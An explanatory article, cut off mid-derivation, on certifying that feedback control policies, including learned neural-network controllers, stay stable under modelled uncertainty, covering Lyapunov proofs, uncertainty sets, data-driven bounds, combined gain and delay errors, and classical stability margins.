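# Certifying that a control policy is robust to external uncertainty, and what a certificate says about the risk of instability

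## Control policies, instability and what a robustness certificate claims

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system. A car's cruise control, for example, reads the speed and sets the throttle. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error until the network's actions earn a high reward. Either kind of policy will meet conditions that its designer did not know exactly, such as wind, a drifting sensor or a motor weaker than its rating. Certifying a policy as robust means proving, or establishing with a statistical bound, that the system keeps a stated property under every condition in a set specified in advance.

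The failure of most concern is instability, which means that the controlled system runs away from its target or oscillates around it. (Machine-learning researchers also call a training run unstable when the network's weights fail to settle. That is a different matter.)

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, as distinct from any model of it. The state is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines what the system does next. For a swinging pendulum, it is the angle and the angular velocity. Connecting the policy to the plant makes a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the state changes the next action. Åström and Murray (2008) caution in *Feedback Systems* that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here because the policy and the plant affect each other, so an engineer has to analyse them together.

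The smallest useful example has a single number for its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t)

Here x(t) is the distance from the target at step t, u(t) is the action, and b is the strength of the actuator, the device that carries out the action. The designer assumes b = 1, so 1 is the nominal value. With no action, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 6.2 after ten steps. Under the policy u = -0.7 x, the next state is 1.2 x - 0.7 x = 0.5 x, so the deviation halves at each step and about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

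A controller can make divergence worse by reacting too strongly. Under u = -2.5 x, the factor becomes 1.2 - 2.5 = -1.3, so each correction pushes the state past the target and leaves it farther away than before. The loop diverges faster than it would with no controller. Åström and Murray count this among the drawbacks of feedback. Feedback makes a system less sensitive to disturbances and to variation in its parts, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in a system that had neither.

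Whether the state converges or diverges may depend on a number the designer only assumed. With u = -0.7x and an unknown b, the factor is 1.2 - 0.7b. If the real actuator's strength is b = 0.2, the factor is 1.06 and the state grows without bound, even though the policy and the design calculation have not changed.

### Stability and how to prove it

An equilibrium is a state at which the loop stays put; in the example it is x = 0. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for all time. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it also converge to it. Under the policy u = -2.2 x, the equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable, because each step multiplies the state by exactly -1.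 A state that starts at 1 therefore flips between 1 and -1 forever.

A linear loop with one state is asymptotically stable exactly when the factor that multiplies the state at each step lies strictly between -1 and 1. With several states, the factor becomes a matrix, and all of its eigenvalues must have magnitude below one. In both cases, stability doesn't depend on where the loop starts.

A nonlinear loop may return to its target from some starting states but not from others. Suppose the actuator in the example cannot push harder than 1. From x = 4, the policy calls for an action of -2.8 but the plant receives -1, so the next state is 4.8 - 1 = 3.8, then 3.56, and the state eventually returns to the target. From x = 6, the next states are 6.2 and 6.44, and the state never returns. At x = 5, the state stays at 5. The set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target is called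 the region of attraction, and here it is everything strictly between -5 and 5.

For most systems, nobody can compute that region exactly, so engineers settle for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it, called the certified region. They also often use invariant sets. A set is invariant if the state, once inside, never leaves. In the example, the interval from -3 to 3 is invariant even with the weak actuator, since the state 3 moves to 2.6. Invariance alone does not imply convergence, because a trajectory can move around inside the set forever without settling.

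The standard method of proof goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. One looks for a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction and so keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Write the closed loop as x(t+1) = g(x(t)) and put the target at zero. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- It is zero at the target: V(0) = 0.
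- It is positive everywhere else: V(x) > 0 for every x other than 0.
- It falls at every step: V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

In continuous time, the last condition becomes dV/dt < 0. If we know only that V never rises, we can conclude that the system is stable, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. Åström and Murray illustrate this with a frictionless hanging pendulum, which swings forever with constant total energy.

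For the scalar loop, we can use V(x) = x². The next state is 0.5x, so V drops to 0.25x², a quarter of its value, at each step. This shows, without simulation, that the loop is stable for every starting state and all future time.

There is a catch when the proof covers only part of the state space. Suppose somebody has shown that V falls at every state inside a box. A trajectory may still step out of the box while V is falling, and land where nobody has proved anything. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on applying a neural-network verification program to control problems, close the gap by shrinking the claim. They take only the states in the box B at which V(x) is below some level ρ, and for each of those they require two things: the next state g(x) lies in B, and

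V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x)

for some fixed κ greater than zero. The next state is then in the box and below the level ρ, so it belongs to the same set, and the argument repeats. The set is invariant, V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, and the whole set lies inside the region of attraction. The scalar loop at b = 1 satisfies this with κ = 0.75.

Finding V is the hard part. Åström and Murray note that a stable system has a Lyapunov function under mild conditions. But it has many, and a badly chosen one can certify a region far smaller than the true region of attraction. A failed search is weak evidence of instability, because a suitable function may exist outside the set that was searched.

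### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a checkable proof or statistical bound showing that a control policy has some property, such as convergence to the target. The claim covers a stated set of disturbances, errors and plants, called the uncertainty set, and a region of starting states. It holds either in every case or with a stated probability and confidence.

A complete claim about the scalar loop with u = -0.7 x reads as follows:

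> If the rest of the model is exact, the state converges to zero from every starting state between -10 and 10 and for every actuator strength b between 0.5 and 1.5, even if b changes from step to step.

Over that range of b, the factor 1.2 - 0.7b lies between 0.15 and 0.85, so |x(t)| is at most 0.85^t times |x(0)|. A sceptic can check this proof in a minute and see that it does not cover a gust of wind, a late measurement or an actuator at a tenth of its strength.

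The claim "the policy u = -0.7 x is robustly stable" cannot be checked because it omits the uncertainty set. It is true if b can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, but false if b can fall to 0.2. Similarly, "stable with 99.9% probability" cannot be checked until someone specifies which quantities are random and how they are distributed.

Researchers use the word "robust" for quite different certified properties. The table lists the common ones, with an example of each for the scalar loop at b = 1. In the examples with a disturbance w, the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t).

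| Property | What it claims | Instance in the scalar loop |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged action | A limited error in the measurement leaves the chosen action as it was, or moves it by no more than a stated amount | A sensor error of up to 0.1 shifts the action by at most 0.07 |
| Lower bound on reward | The total reward does not fall below a stated number | If each step earns -x², the total from any start between -1 and 1 is at least -4/3 |
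| Staying out of a bad set | No trajectory from the permitted starts ever enters the forbidden states | From a start between -1 and 1, the state never exceeds 2 in size |
| Staying in an invariant set | Once inside, the state never leaves, whatever the permitted disturbance does | With disturbances of at most 0.1, the state stays between -0.2 and 0.2 |
| Input-to-state stability | The effect of the start dies out, and what remains is in proportion to the largest disturbance | The size of x(t) is at most 0.5 to the power t times its starting size, plus twice the largest disturbance |
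| Bounded L2 gain | The total energy of the response is at most a fixed multiple of the total energy of the disturbance | From rest, the root of the summed squares of x is at most twice that of w |
| Asymptotic stability | Trajectories that start near the target stay near it and converge to it | The state halves at every step |

Certificates for the action or the reward do not by themselves establish stability. Proofs that a control loop avoids forbidden states usually use an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that the system is safe if an invariant set contains every permitted starting state and no forbidden state. A barrier function marks out such a set. Any Lyapunov function V gives a family of barrier functions, because the states where V is below a given level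 form an invariant set.

A persistent disturbance can keep the state from converging to zero. In the scalar loop, a constant push of 0.1 holds the state at 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Engineers therefore also use "stable" in a second sense. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online summary of the opening chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook, calls a closed loop stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Someone reading a certificate has to find out which sense its author meant.

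### Sound methods, conservative methods and tests

A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim about the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves each claim or finds a counterexample. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete because they replace an exact calculation with an approximation that takes less computation and errs only by failing to certify some true claims. A method's conservatism is the gap between what is true of the loop and what the method can prove.

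The scalar loop shows where the gap comes from. Suppose we want to prove that every state between 0 and 1 leads to a next state between -1 and 1. The next state actually lies between 0 and 0.5. A crude method computes the range of 1.2x, which is 0 to 1.2, and the range of 0.7x, which is 0 to 0.7, then subtracts them as if the two terms could vary independently. The result, -0.7 to 1.2, is a correct bound, but it doesn't prove the claim because 1.2 is over the limit. The bound is too wide because both terms contain the same x and so can't vary independently. Cutting the interval in half tightens the bounds enough to prove the claim. The same method then gives -0.35 to 0.6 for states from 0 to 0.5, and -0.1 to 0.85 for states from 0.5 to 1.

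The program in Li and colleagues' tutorial works similarly, but with much better bounds. It first searches for a counterexample, then makes one quick pass with safe bounds. If that is inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller and smaller pieces until it has a proof, finds a violation or runs out of time. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result gives no information about the loop, not even a mild warning or reassurance.

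Soundness is relative to the model. If a sound method certifies the claim above about b between 0.5 and 1.5, the claim is true of the equation. Even a careful proof cannot establish whether the motor on the bench obeys that equation.

In testing, by contrast, a single failed run proves that a policy can fail, and proves it for the real plant if the run took place there. Successful runs prove nothing about the infinitely many states between those tested. Imagine a policy that equals -0.7 x everywhere except within a millionth of x = 0.3, where it equals -0.2 x. Inside that interval the next state is 1.2 x - 0.2 x = x, so a trajectory that enters it stays there forever. If a tester draws starting states uniformly between -1 and 1, about three in a million lead to trajectories that get stuck, including some that start near 0.6, because the state halves at each step outside the interval. A thousand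 random tests will all pass with a probability of 99.7%. The policy is contrived, but neural networks are not generally guaranteed to behave smoothly between tested points, and Li and colleagues want formal verification in safety-critical uses because they consider testing alone inadequate.

Tests can still support a weaker, statistical certificate. If a thousand independent runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of starting states drawn in the same way would fail. The 0.3% is a bound on the control loop's failure rate, and the 95% confidence level allows for the chance that the tester happened to draw unusually favorable states. Neither number applies to starting states that are chosen deliberately or come from a different distribution.

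### How robustness became a subject of its own

Before control theory used the word "robustness", engineers were already concerned with stability margins. In the first half of the twentieth century, those who designed feedback amplifiers and single control loops routinely asked how far a loop was from instability. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, this question was then neglected. From about 1959 theorists turned to methods that yield an optimal controller for a given model, and in early 1975 the mathematical problems they posed still did not allow for the possibility that the model was wrong.

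The leading method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which finds the policy that minimises an average quadratic cost for a linear model with random noise. Attempts to use it on realistic problems went badly. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which, in simulations with moderately rough seas and nonlinear dynamics, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. Safonov and Fan attribute the trouble to inadequate attention to stability margins in systems with several loops.

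In 1975 P. K. Wong proved that the simpler LQ controllers, which measure the whole state directly, tolerate a halving of the gain in every control channel at once, or any increase in it. (The gain is the strength with which an action takes effect, like b in the scalar loop.) The next year, Safonov and Michael Athans showed that these controllers also tolerate 60 degrees of phase shift, which is roughly a shift in timing. In real systems the whole state is seldom measured, so full LQG control adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. It was unclear whether any of the guarantees still held with the filter until Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that none do, using a counterexample with only two states and one control channel.

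An optimal policy could thus be arbitrarily close to instability with no sign of this in the optimisation. Over the following years, control theorists developed methods for measuring how large a modelling error a control loop can tolerate without becoming unstable. These methods work best when the plant and the policy are both close to linear.

Learned policies reopened the question of robustness. Reinforcement learning, like LQG, searches for a policy that scores well on the plant or simulator at hand, and a high score there doesn't show how the policy will perform on similar plants. The policy is now also a neural network, so linear margin calculations apply at best near a single operating point. A 2022 survey by Dawson and colleagues described learned controllers as performing well but lacking guarantees. General numerical methods for finding Lyapunov functions were barely ten years old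 then, and the best known of them, sum-of-squares programming, handled only polynomial dynamics and scaled poorly with the number of states. The survey covered methods that instead train a second network, alongside the policy, to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function.

A trained certificate is only a candidate until a verifier has checked its conditions at every state in the region. This check has become much faster. For example, the verifier in Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial uses a graphics processor to bound tens of thousands of pieces of the state space at a time. It takes the user's model and uncertainty set as given.

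## Describing the uncertainty at every stage of the control loop

A certificate that lets only the actuator strength vary assumes a perfect sensor, an instant computer and no wind. A fuller description of the scalar loop has an unknown at each place where the real loop can differ from the model:

> y(t) = x(t) + v(t)
>
> u(t) = -0.7 y(t - d)
>
> x(t+1) = a x(t) + b sat(u(t)) + δ(t) + w(t)

Here y is the measurement, v is its error, and d is a delay counted in steps. The plant's own growth factor is a, and sat clips the command at the actuator's limit. Behaviour that the model leaves out is δ, and outside forces are w. In the nominal loop, a = 1.2, b = 1, nothing is clipped, and the other terms are zero. The uncertainty set specifies how far each of these may deviate from its nominal value, and in what combinations.

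### Once round the loop

Sensor error includes noise, which changes from reading to reading, and bias, which stays constant. Two errors of the same size can have different effects. A constant bias of 0.1 moves the resting point of the scalar loop to -0.14. An error that flips between 0.1 and -0.1 at every step moves the state by less than 0.05, because successive errors partly cancel. If the set is defined only by the bound that |v(t)| is at most 0.1, it contains both errors, and the certificate has to allow for the bias.

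Few policies see the whole state. A drone may measure its position and have to infer its velocity, and an estimator does this by running a copy of the model alongside the plant. Suppose that in the scalar loop the policy acts on an estimate x̂, which follows

x̂(t+1) = 1.2 x̂(t) + u(t) + L (y(t) - x̂(t)),

where L sets how strongly a measurement corrects the estimate. With a perfect sensor, the error e = x - x̂ obeys

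e(t+1) = (1.2 - L) e(t) + (b - 1) u(t).

If b is exactly 1, the estimation error dies out on its own for any L between 0.2 and 2.2. For any other b, each action affects the error, and the error changes the next action. Representing the error as a ball of fixed size around the estimate leaves out this feedback. It is safer to include the estimator's equations in the closed-loop model and attach the uncertainty to b and the sensor. Doyle's 1978 counterexample, in which a loop with a Kalman filter had no guaranteed stability margin, is a reason to do this.

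Delay arises because the computer reads the sensor at intervals, takes time to calculate and holds each action until the next one is ready. A delay of d whole steps can be modeled exactly. For d = 1, one adds x(t-1) to the state as a second number. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) instead treats delay as a phase shift, a lag measured as a fraction of a cycle. A delay of τ seconds shifts a sine wave of ω radians per second by ωτ radians. Ten milliseconds of delay shifts the wave by 0.6 degrees at 1 radian per second and by 57 degrees at 100, so a delay that leaves a slow loop stable can destabilize a fast one.

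An actuator can be weaker or stronger than its rating, which is an error in b, and it can saturate at its limit. Saturation acts like a loss of strength that grows with the command. If the limit is 1, then at x = 5 the policy commands -3.5 but the actuator delivers -1, so the effective strength is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. The region of attraction ended at 5 because this is also the smallest constant b at which the loop is on the edge of stability. If the state stays between -4 and 4, the actuator delivers at least 0.357 of the commanded action. Control engineers call this a sector bound because the curve of delivered against commanded action lies in the wedge between two straight lines.

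Plant parameters, such as a mass or the growth factor a, usually get an interval each. Together the intervals make a box, which may include plants that cannot exist. Suppose a lies between 1.1 and 1.4 and b between 0.5 and 1.5. The corner with a = 1.4 and b = 0.5 gives a closed-loop factor of 1.05, which is unstable, so no sound method can certify the box. But a lighter load might raise both a and b, so that the fastest-growing plant always has a strong actuator. That corner would then never occur, and a slanted set that excludes it might be certifiable.

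Some errors do not fit into a or b because they involve dynamics that the model lacks, such as an arm that flexes or a motor whose current takes time to build up. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) puts these dynamics into a separate block, which takes a signal α from the loop and returns a signal δ. In the version the paper takes from classical robust control, the largest value of δ may not exceed γ times the largest value of α, but the block is otherwise unrestricted. In the scalar loop, α could be the command u, and γ = 0.3 would mean that hidden motor dynamics distort the command by up to 30%.

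Outside forces act whatever the policy does. Wind, a passenger stepping aboard and friction on a wet rail all enter as w(t).

### What kind of set to choose

The unknowns need limits, and the form of the limit decides which methods can use it.

| Type of set | Instance in the scalar loop | What speaks for it | Methods that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball: a limit on a signal's size | Every w(t) is at most 0.1 | A single number that anyone can compare with records | Neural-network verifiers, invariant sets, computation of all reachable states |
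| Parameter interval | b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 | Keeps its physical meaning and allows a proof of convergence to zero | Verifiers, with b as one more input; matrix inequalities |
| Sector bound | The actuator delivers between 0.357 and 1 times the command | Covers saturation without its exact curve | Quadratic constraints |
| Bounded-gain block | Hidden dynamics distort the command by at most 30% | Covers dynamics of unknown order | Small-gain tests, quadratic constraints; verifiers after a rewriting |
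| Probability distribution | b is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 | Gives rare extremes little weight | Random sampling and other statistical methods |

A quadratic constraint is an inequality in the squares and products of a component's input and output. If s is the delivered action and u the command, the sector bound in the table becomes (s - 0.357u)(u - s) ≥ 0. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) note in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* that such constraints can also describe gain bounds and multiplication by any matrix in a polytope, a flat-sided set like the slanted one above. The integral quadratic constraint is a more general version that sums the inequality over time. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) state in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* that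 the integral constraint captures unmodelled dynamics, time delays and nonlinearities of limited slope. If a sector bound holds only for small commands, a further proof is needed that the loop never leaves the range where the bound holds.

The neural-network verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, described in the previous section, works on boxes with finite sides, but the output of a bounded-gain block has no fixed limit because it can grow with the input. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore write the output as a direction times a strength, where the strength is γ times the size of the input times a number between -1 and 1. In the scalar loop, this gives δ = 0.3 s |u| with s between -1 and 1, so s fits in a box. This method requires that the block's input can be computed from the state and the disturbance, perhaps with some extra conditions. The verifier can then handle the network and the known dynamics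 directly, so the constraint covers only what is unknown. Replacing known nonlinearities with quadratic constraints as well makes the calculation easier but the result more conservative.

Specifying a probability distribution takes more knowledge than specifying a range, and we know least about the tails. One compromise is to specify a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Frequency Response Estimation Using Non-Steady-State Frequency-Domain Data* (2026) starts from the recorded noise samples and includes every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of them. That distance is roughly the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The estimate must then work even for the worst distribution in the set.

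What can be proved also depends on how one models an error. Suppose b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If we model the error as an interval for b, each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.36 and 0.64, so the state provably goes to zero. Someone who has only seen states between -1 and 1 could instead treat the error as a disturbance of at most 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The best provable claim is then that the state ends up within 0.28 of zero, and even the disturbance bound is false at x = 10, where the error is 1.4. The stability proof depends on the fact that a parameter error scales with the state, unlike an ordinary disturbance.

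How long a disturbance lasts also matters. A one-off disturbance, such as a kick, has finite energy, meaning that the sum of its squares converges, whereas the energy of a steady crosswind grows for as long as it blows. For a push of 0.1 that lasts 10,000 steps, the scalar loop's L2 gain of 2 guarantees only that the state stays within 20, although the true limit is 0.2. A persistent disturbance is better described by a bound on its size at each step. This was a main point of Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper, and the integral-quadratic-constraint methods for neural policies that they cite assumed perturbations of bounded energy. They also devised an attack that found failures which exhaustive random simulation had missed. The scalar loop suggests why, since its worst disturbance always pushes the same way, and ten pushes of ±0.1 with random signs all agree only about once in 500 tries.

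Finally, an unknown parameter can stay constant, jump at any step, or drift at a limited rate. In Zenati and colleagues' notation, the last case has one range for the parameter's value and another for its rate of change.

### Getting the sizes from data

System identification fits a model to recorded inputs and outputs. Fitting usually makes the average error small, but a small average doesn't bound the worst deviation. The size of the uncertainty set has to come from the residuals, which are the differences between the fitted model's outputs and the measurements.

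Say an engineer tests three motors and finds b = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. Around the nominal value of 1, the interval must reach 30% either way. Moving the nominal value to 1.05 brings this down to 24%. For dynamic errors one does the same thing frequency by frequency. A frequency response records how much a plant amplifies and shifts a sine wave at each frequency. *dkpy* (2025), a paper on a Python package for robust control, gives a procedure in three steps:

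1. Compute the residual between the nominal model and each measured plant at every frequency.
2. Find the smallest weight at each frequency that accounts for all the residuals.
3. Fit a stable filter that lies on or above those weights everywhere.

The weight then multiplies a block whose gain is at most 1. The weight can change with frequency, so the uncertainty set can be wider at frequencies where the model is less accurate.

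Real plants need a description of uncertainty that varies with frequency. Seiler and colleagues plot frequency responses from experiments on many hard disk drives, supplied by the manufacturer Seagate, against one low-order model of the kind used for design. The model fits all the drives up to about 2 or 3 radians per second, on a frequency axis normalised for proprietary reasons. Above that, the drives differ from the model and from each other in both gain and phase. They write that a standard safety margin might be enough for a controller that acts only below this frequency, but not for a faster one. A single percentage for "model error" would be too large at low frequencies and too small at high ones.

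Gain and phase errors that occur together can be modeled by multiplying the loop by a complex number f from a disk containing 1. The balanced disk that allows the gain to halve or double also allows a phase shift of up to 37 degrees when the gain is unchanged. An engineer who knows roughly which sensor or actuator dynamics the model neglects can pick the smallest disk that covers them.

Neither procedure predicts how the next drive off the line will behave. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) address that question for sets in the time domain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They keep a given nominal model, which may be nonlinear, and choose the shapes of the sets for the initial state, inputs, disturbances and sensor noise. A linear program then finds the scale factors that make the model's set of reachable outputs as small as possible while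 still accounting for every recorded run. For nonlinear models, they enlarge the sets further to compensate for the linearisation used in the program.

The guarantee for new runs is easiest to see with a single scale factor. Take 99 independent recordings of a disturbance and use the largest as the limit. The next recording is equally likely to hold any rank among the hundred, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 1 in 100. With d scale factors and n recorded runs, the expected share of new runs that the sets cover is at least

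1 - d/(n + 1).

A second formula gives the confidence that this particular data set has produced a given level of coverage. For a pendulum with five scale factors, 500 runs give at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Using more scale factors describes the errors in finer detail but requires more data.

Lützow and colleagues distinguish several ways a model can account for measurements. Reachset conformance requires every measured output to lie in the range that the model can reach at that step. Trace conformance requires one choice of disturbances to reproduce the whole output record, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the measured states as well. The sets they fitted to the pendulum for reachset conformance covered 99% of new runs step by step but reproduced none of them as whole records. Such sets are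 enough to prove that the output avoids a forbidden range. A claim about the pattern of the output over time needs trace conformance, and a claim about internal states needs simulation conformance. Requiring simulation conformance made the sets of a simulated quadrotor about 1.7 times as large in each output dimension.

On measurements from a KUKA industrial robot, the sets covered about 98% of unseen half-second windows, slightly above the formula's guaranteed minimum of 97%. All these guarantees assume that the recorded runs and the later ones come independently from the same distribution, and Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when operating conditions change.

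That condition is hard to meet for a control policy, because the policy determines which states the plant visits. If the network is retrained, the old recordings no longer represent the distribution of states it will produce. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrated sets of reachable states on one distribution of runs, then changed the initial states and the controller. The paper's own method stayed above its target of 95% coverage. In the hardest case, coverage fell to 66.7% and 11.3% for two comparison methods, whose sets were smaller. One of those two methods kept 97% coverage under a different feedback controller, so good coverage after one change doesn't mean a method will keep it after another.

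An alternative is to keep learning the uncertainty set while the loop runs. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does this for predictive control, where the controller plans some steps ahead and replans as it goes. The method uses a statistical model of the prediction error to select the most critical scenarios and builds the set around them. Its coverage guarantee holds only once the number of candidate scenarios and the amount of training data have passed thresholds that depend on the accepted risk. The loop therefore needs other protection early in operation, when there is little data.

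### Gain and delay together

The scalar loop shows why one proof must cover all these sets together. Without delay, its factor is 1.2 - 0.7b, and the loop is stable for every constant b between 0.29 and 3.14. At b = 1.5 the factor is 0.15, so the stronger actuator speeds up convergence.

Now let the policy act on the previous measurement, u(t) = -0.7 x(t-1). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) - 0.7b x(t-1),

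and it is stable when both roots of z² - 1.2z + 0.7b have magnitude below one. At b = 1 the roots are complex, with magnitude √0.7, or 0.84. The loop oscillates and settles.

With the delay and b = 1.5, the magnitude is √1.05, or about 1.02. The state oscillates with a period of about seven steps, and the swings double in size roughly every 28 steps. Neither change alone destabilizes the loop. Together they do, because the delayed correction is based on a deviation that has already shrunk or changed sign, and the strong actuator amplifies that outdated correction. One step of delay lowers the upper limit on stable b to 1.43, less than half its value without delay.

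A loop can therefore be unstable even if one valid certificate covers b between 0.5 and 1.5 without delay and another covers one step of delay at b = 1, because neither covers one step of delay when b differs from 1. A certificate for both uncertainties has to specify a set of pairs, such as a delay of one step with b between 0.5 and 1.4.

A complete description of the uncertainty also includes whether b can change over time. With the delay, the loop is stable for every constant b from 0.5 to 1.4, but it is unstable if b repeats the cycle 0.5, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4. The larger eigenvalue of the product of the four step matrices has magnitude 1.045, so the state grows by about 4.5% per cycle. This could not happen without the delay, because the state would then be a single number that shrinks at every step. With the delay, the state has two numbers, and a step can shrink one combination of them while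 stretching another, so changes in b can be timed to make the stretching accumulate. A motor that weakens over an hour as it warms up will never follow such a cycle. Limiting how fast b can change would exclude the cycle and could make it possible to prove that the motor's loop is stable.

### Common mistakes

The tools for bounding a neural network's output were developed around image classifiers, whose outputs don't affect their next input. Applied to a policy, they certify only that a small measurement error causes a small change in the action. This is equally true of u = -0.7x in the stable loop and in the loop with delay and b = 1.5. Wang and colleagues, who say they were the first to apply these tools to a feedback loop, used the network's bounds as one of several conditions. The others concern the uncertainty block and how signals return through the plant. Errors also add up in the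 stable loop, so a persistent sensor error of 0.1 can shift the state by 0.14, which can't be calculated from the network alone.

Testing one channel at a time is an older habit. Seiler and colleagues give the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. If f₁ and f₂ are the factors by which the real actuator strengths differ from the model, working out the closed loop shows that it is stable exactly when f₁ + f₂ > 0 and

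f₁f₂ + 100 (1 - f₁)(1 - f₂) > 0.

If f₂ is 1, the second term is zero and the satellite is stable for any positive f₁. The same is true for f₂ when f₁ is 1, so an engineer who checks each input separately would conclude that the design is extremely robust. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the expression is 0.99 - 1, which is negative, so errors of 10% in opposite directions are enough to make the satellite unstable. When both factors vary independently, the analysis by Seiler and colleagues guarantees stability only if both stay between 0.905 and 1.105.

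A third mistake is to choose the uncertainty set because the proof succeeds on it. Computing the largest set that a method can certify is fine if that set is then compared with the known errors, as Seiler and colleagues do using the smallest disk that covers those errors. The mistake is to leave out the comparison, or to trim the set after a failed proof and report what is left as if it described the plant. If motors in the field have strengths up to 1.45, a certificate that stops at 1.4 is true but doesn't cover the strongest ones.

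Researchers outside control theory have begun to treat this as a problem in its own right. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) takes an already chosen robustness setting, such as the radius of a ball, and assesses how much protection it gives against real outcomes. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the later decision influence the shape of the set, so that it is tight in the directions that most affect the objective, but keeps a required coverage level as a constraint. A control engineer could likewise reshape the set to help the proof, provided that it still covers the plant's recorded behaviour at the stated rate, preferably on runs not used in the reshaping.

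## Stability margins and quadratic constraints

The oldest way to certify a loop is to calculate how large an error would make it unstable, then compare that with the errors that will occur in operation. For a linear loop, the calculation needs only the loop transfer function L, which describes how one pass through the policy and the plant changes a sine wave. At a frequency of ω radians per second, the magnitude of the complex number L(jω) is the amplification and its angle is the phase shift, where j is the square root of -1.

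The policy pushes against the deviation, so the wave also changes sign on its way round. If L(jω) = -1, the two minus signs cancel and the wave returns unchanged. It then keeps circulating without growing or dying out, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

### Gain and phase margins

Suppose the real loop is f × L, where f is a factor that the designer assumed to be 1. The loop's response is a sum of terms e^(st), and it dies out if every exponent s has a negative real part. Engineers call these exponents poles. As Seiler and colleagues explain, the poles move continuously when f moves away from 1, so a stable loop can become unstable only when a pole reaches the imaginary axis at some s = jω. This happens exactly when

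1 + f L(jω) = 0.

The gain margins are the real values of f, one above 1 and one below, at which the loop first loses stability. The phase margin is the smallest phase shift that has this effect when the amplification is unchanged. Seiler and colleagues compute both for the loop

L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

With s = jω, the denominator becomes (10 - 10ω²) + j(10ω - ω³), and the rest is arithmetic:

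1. L is real and negative where the imaginary part is zero, at ω = √10, or 3.16. The denominator there is 10 - 100 = -90, so L = -0.278. Multiplying by 90/25 = 3.6 brings it to -1, so the upper gain margin is 3.6. Lowering the gain never destabilises this loop, so the lower margin is 0.
2. L has magnitude 1 where the denominator has magnitude 25, at about ω = 1.78. Its angle there is -150.9 degrees. A further lag of 29.1 degrees brings it to -180 degrees, which is the point -1, so the phase margin is 29.1 degrees.

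At 1.78 radians per second, 29.1 degrees of lag corresponds to a delay of 0.29 seconds, the longest the loop can tolerate.

The scalar loop from the earlier sections, with policy u = -0.7x, has gain margins of 0.29 and 3.14, the limits already found for b. Its phase margin is 56 degrees, at a frequency of about 36 degrees per step. The ratio of the two gives a delay margin of about 1.6 steps, so the loop stays stable with one step of added delay and becomes unstable with two.

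Engineers usually give gain margins in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so a doubling is about 6 dB. Seiler and colleagues cite 6 dB in either direction and 45 degrees as a typical requirement. By that rule, their loop has plenty of gain margin and too little phase margin.

Aviation authorities have written stability margins into their rules. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced a 1975 Air Force specification for the flight controls of piloted aircraft. For new designs, it prescribes an industry standard, SAE International's *Aerospace* (2007), which tabulates gain and phase margin requirements. For civil transport aircraft, *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) cites the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations.

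### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Doyle's counterexample of 1978, from a paper whose abstract consists of the words "There are none", shows how little margin an LQG controller can have. The plant has two states, a disturbance w and a measurement y with noise v:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The cost adds q(x₁ + x₂)² to u², and n is the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal policy multiplies the estimated states by k = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal estimator multiplies its correction by h = 2 + √(4 + n). If the actuator's true strength is b while the estimator assumes 1, the loop can be stable only if

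b < 1 + 1/(kh).

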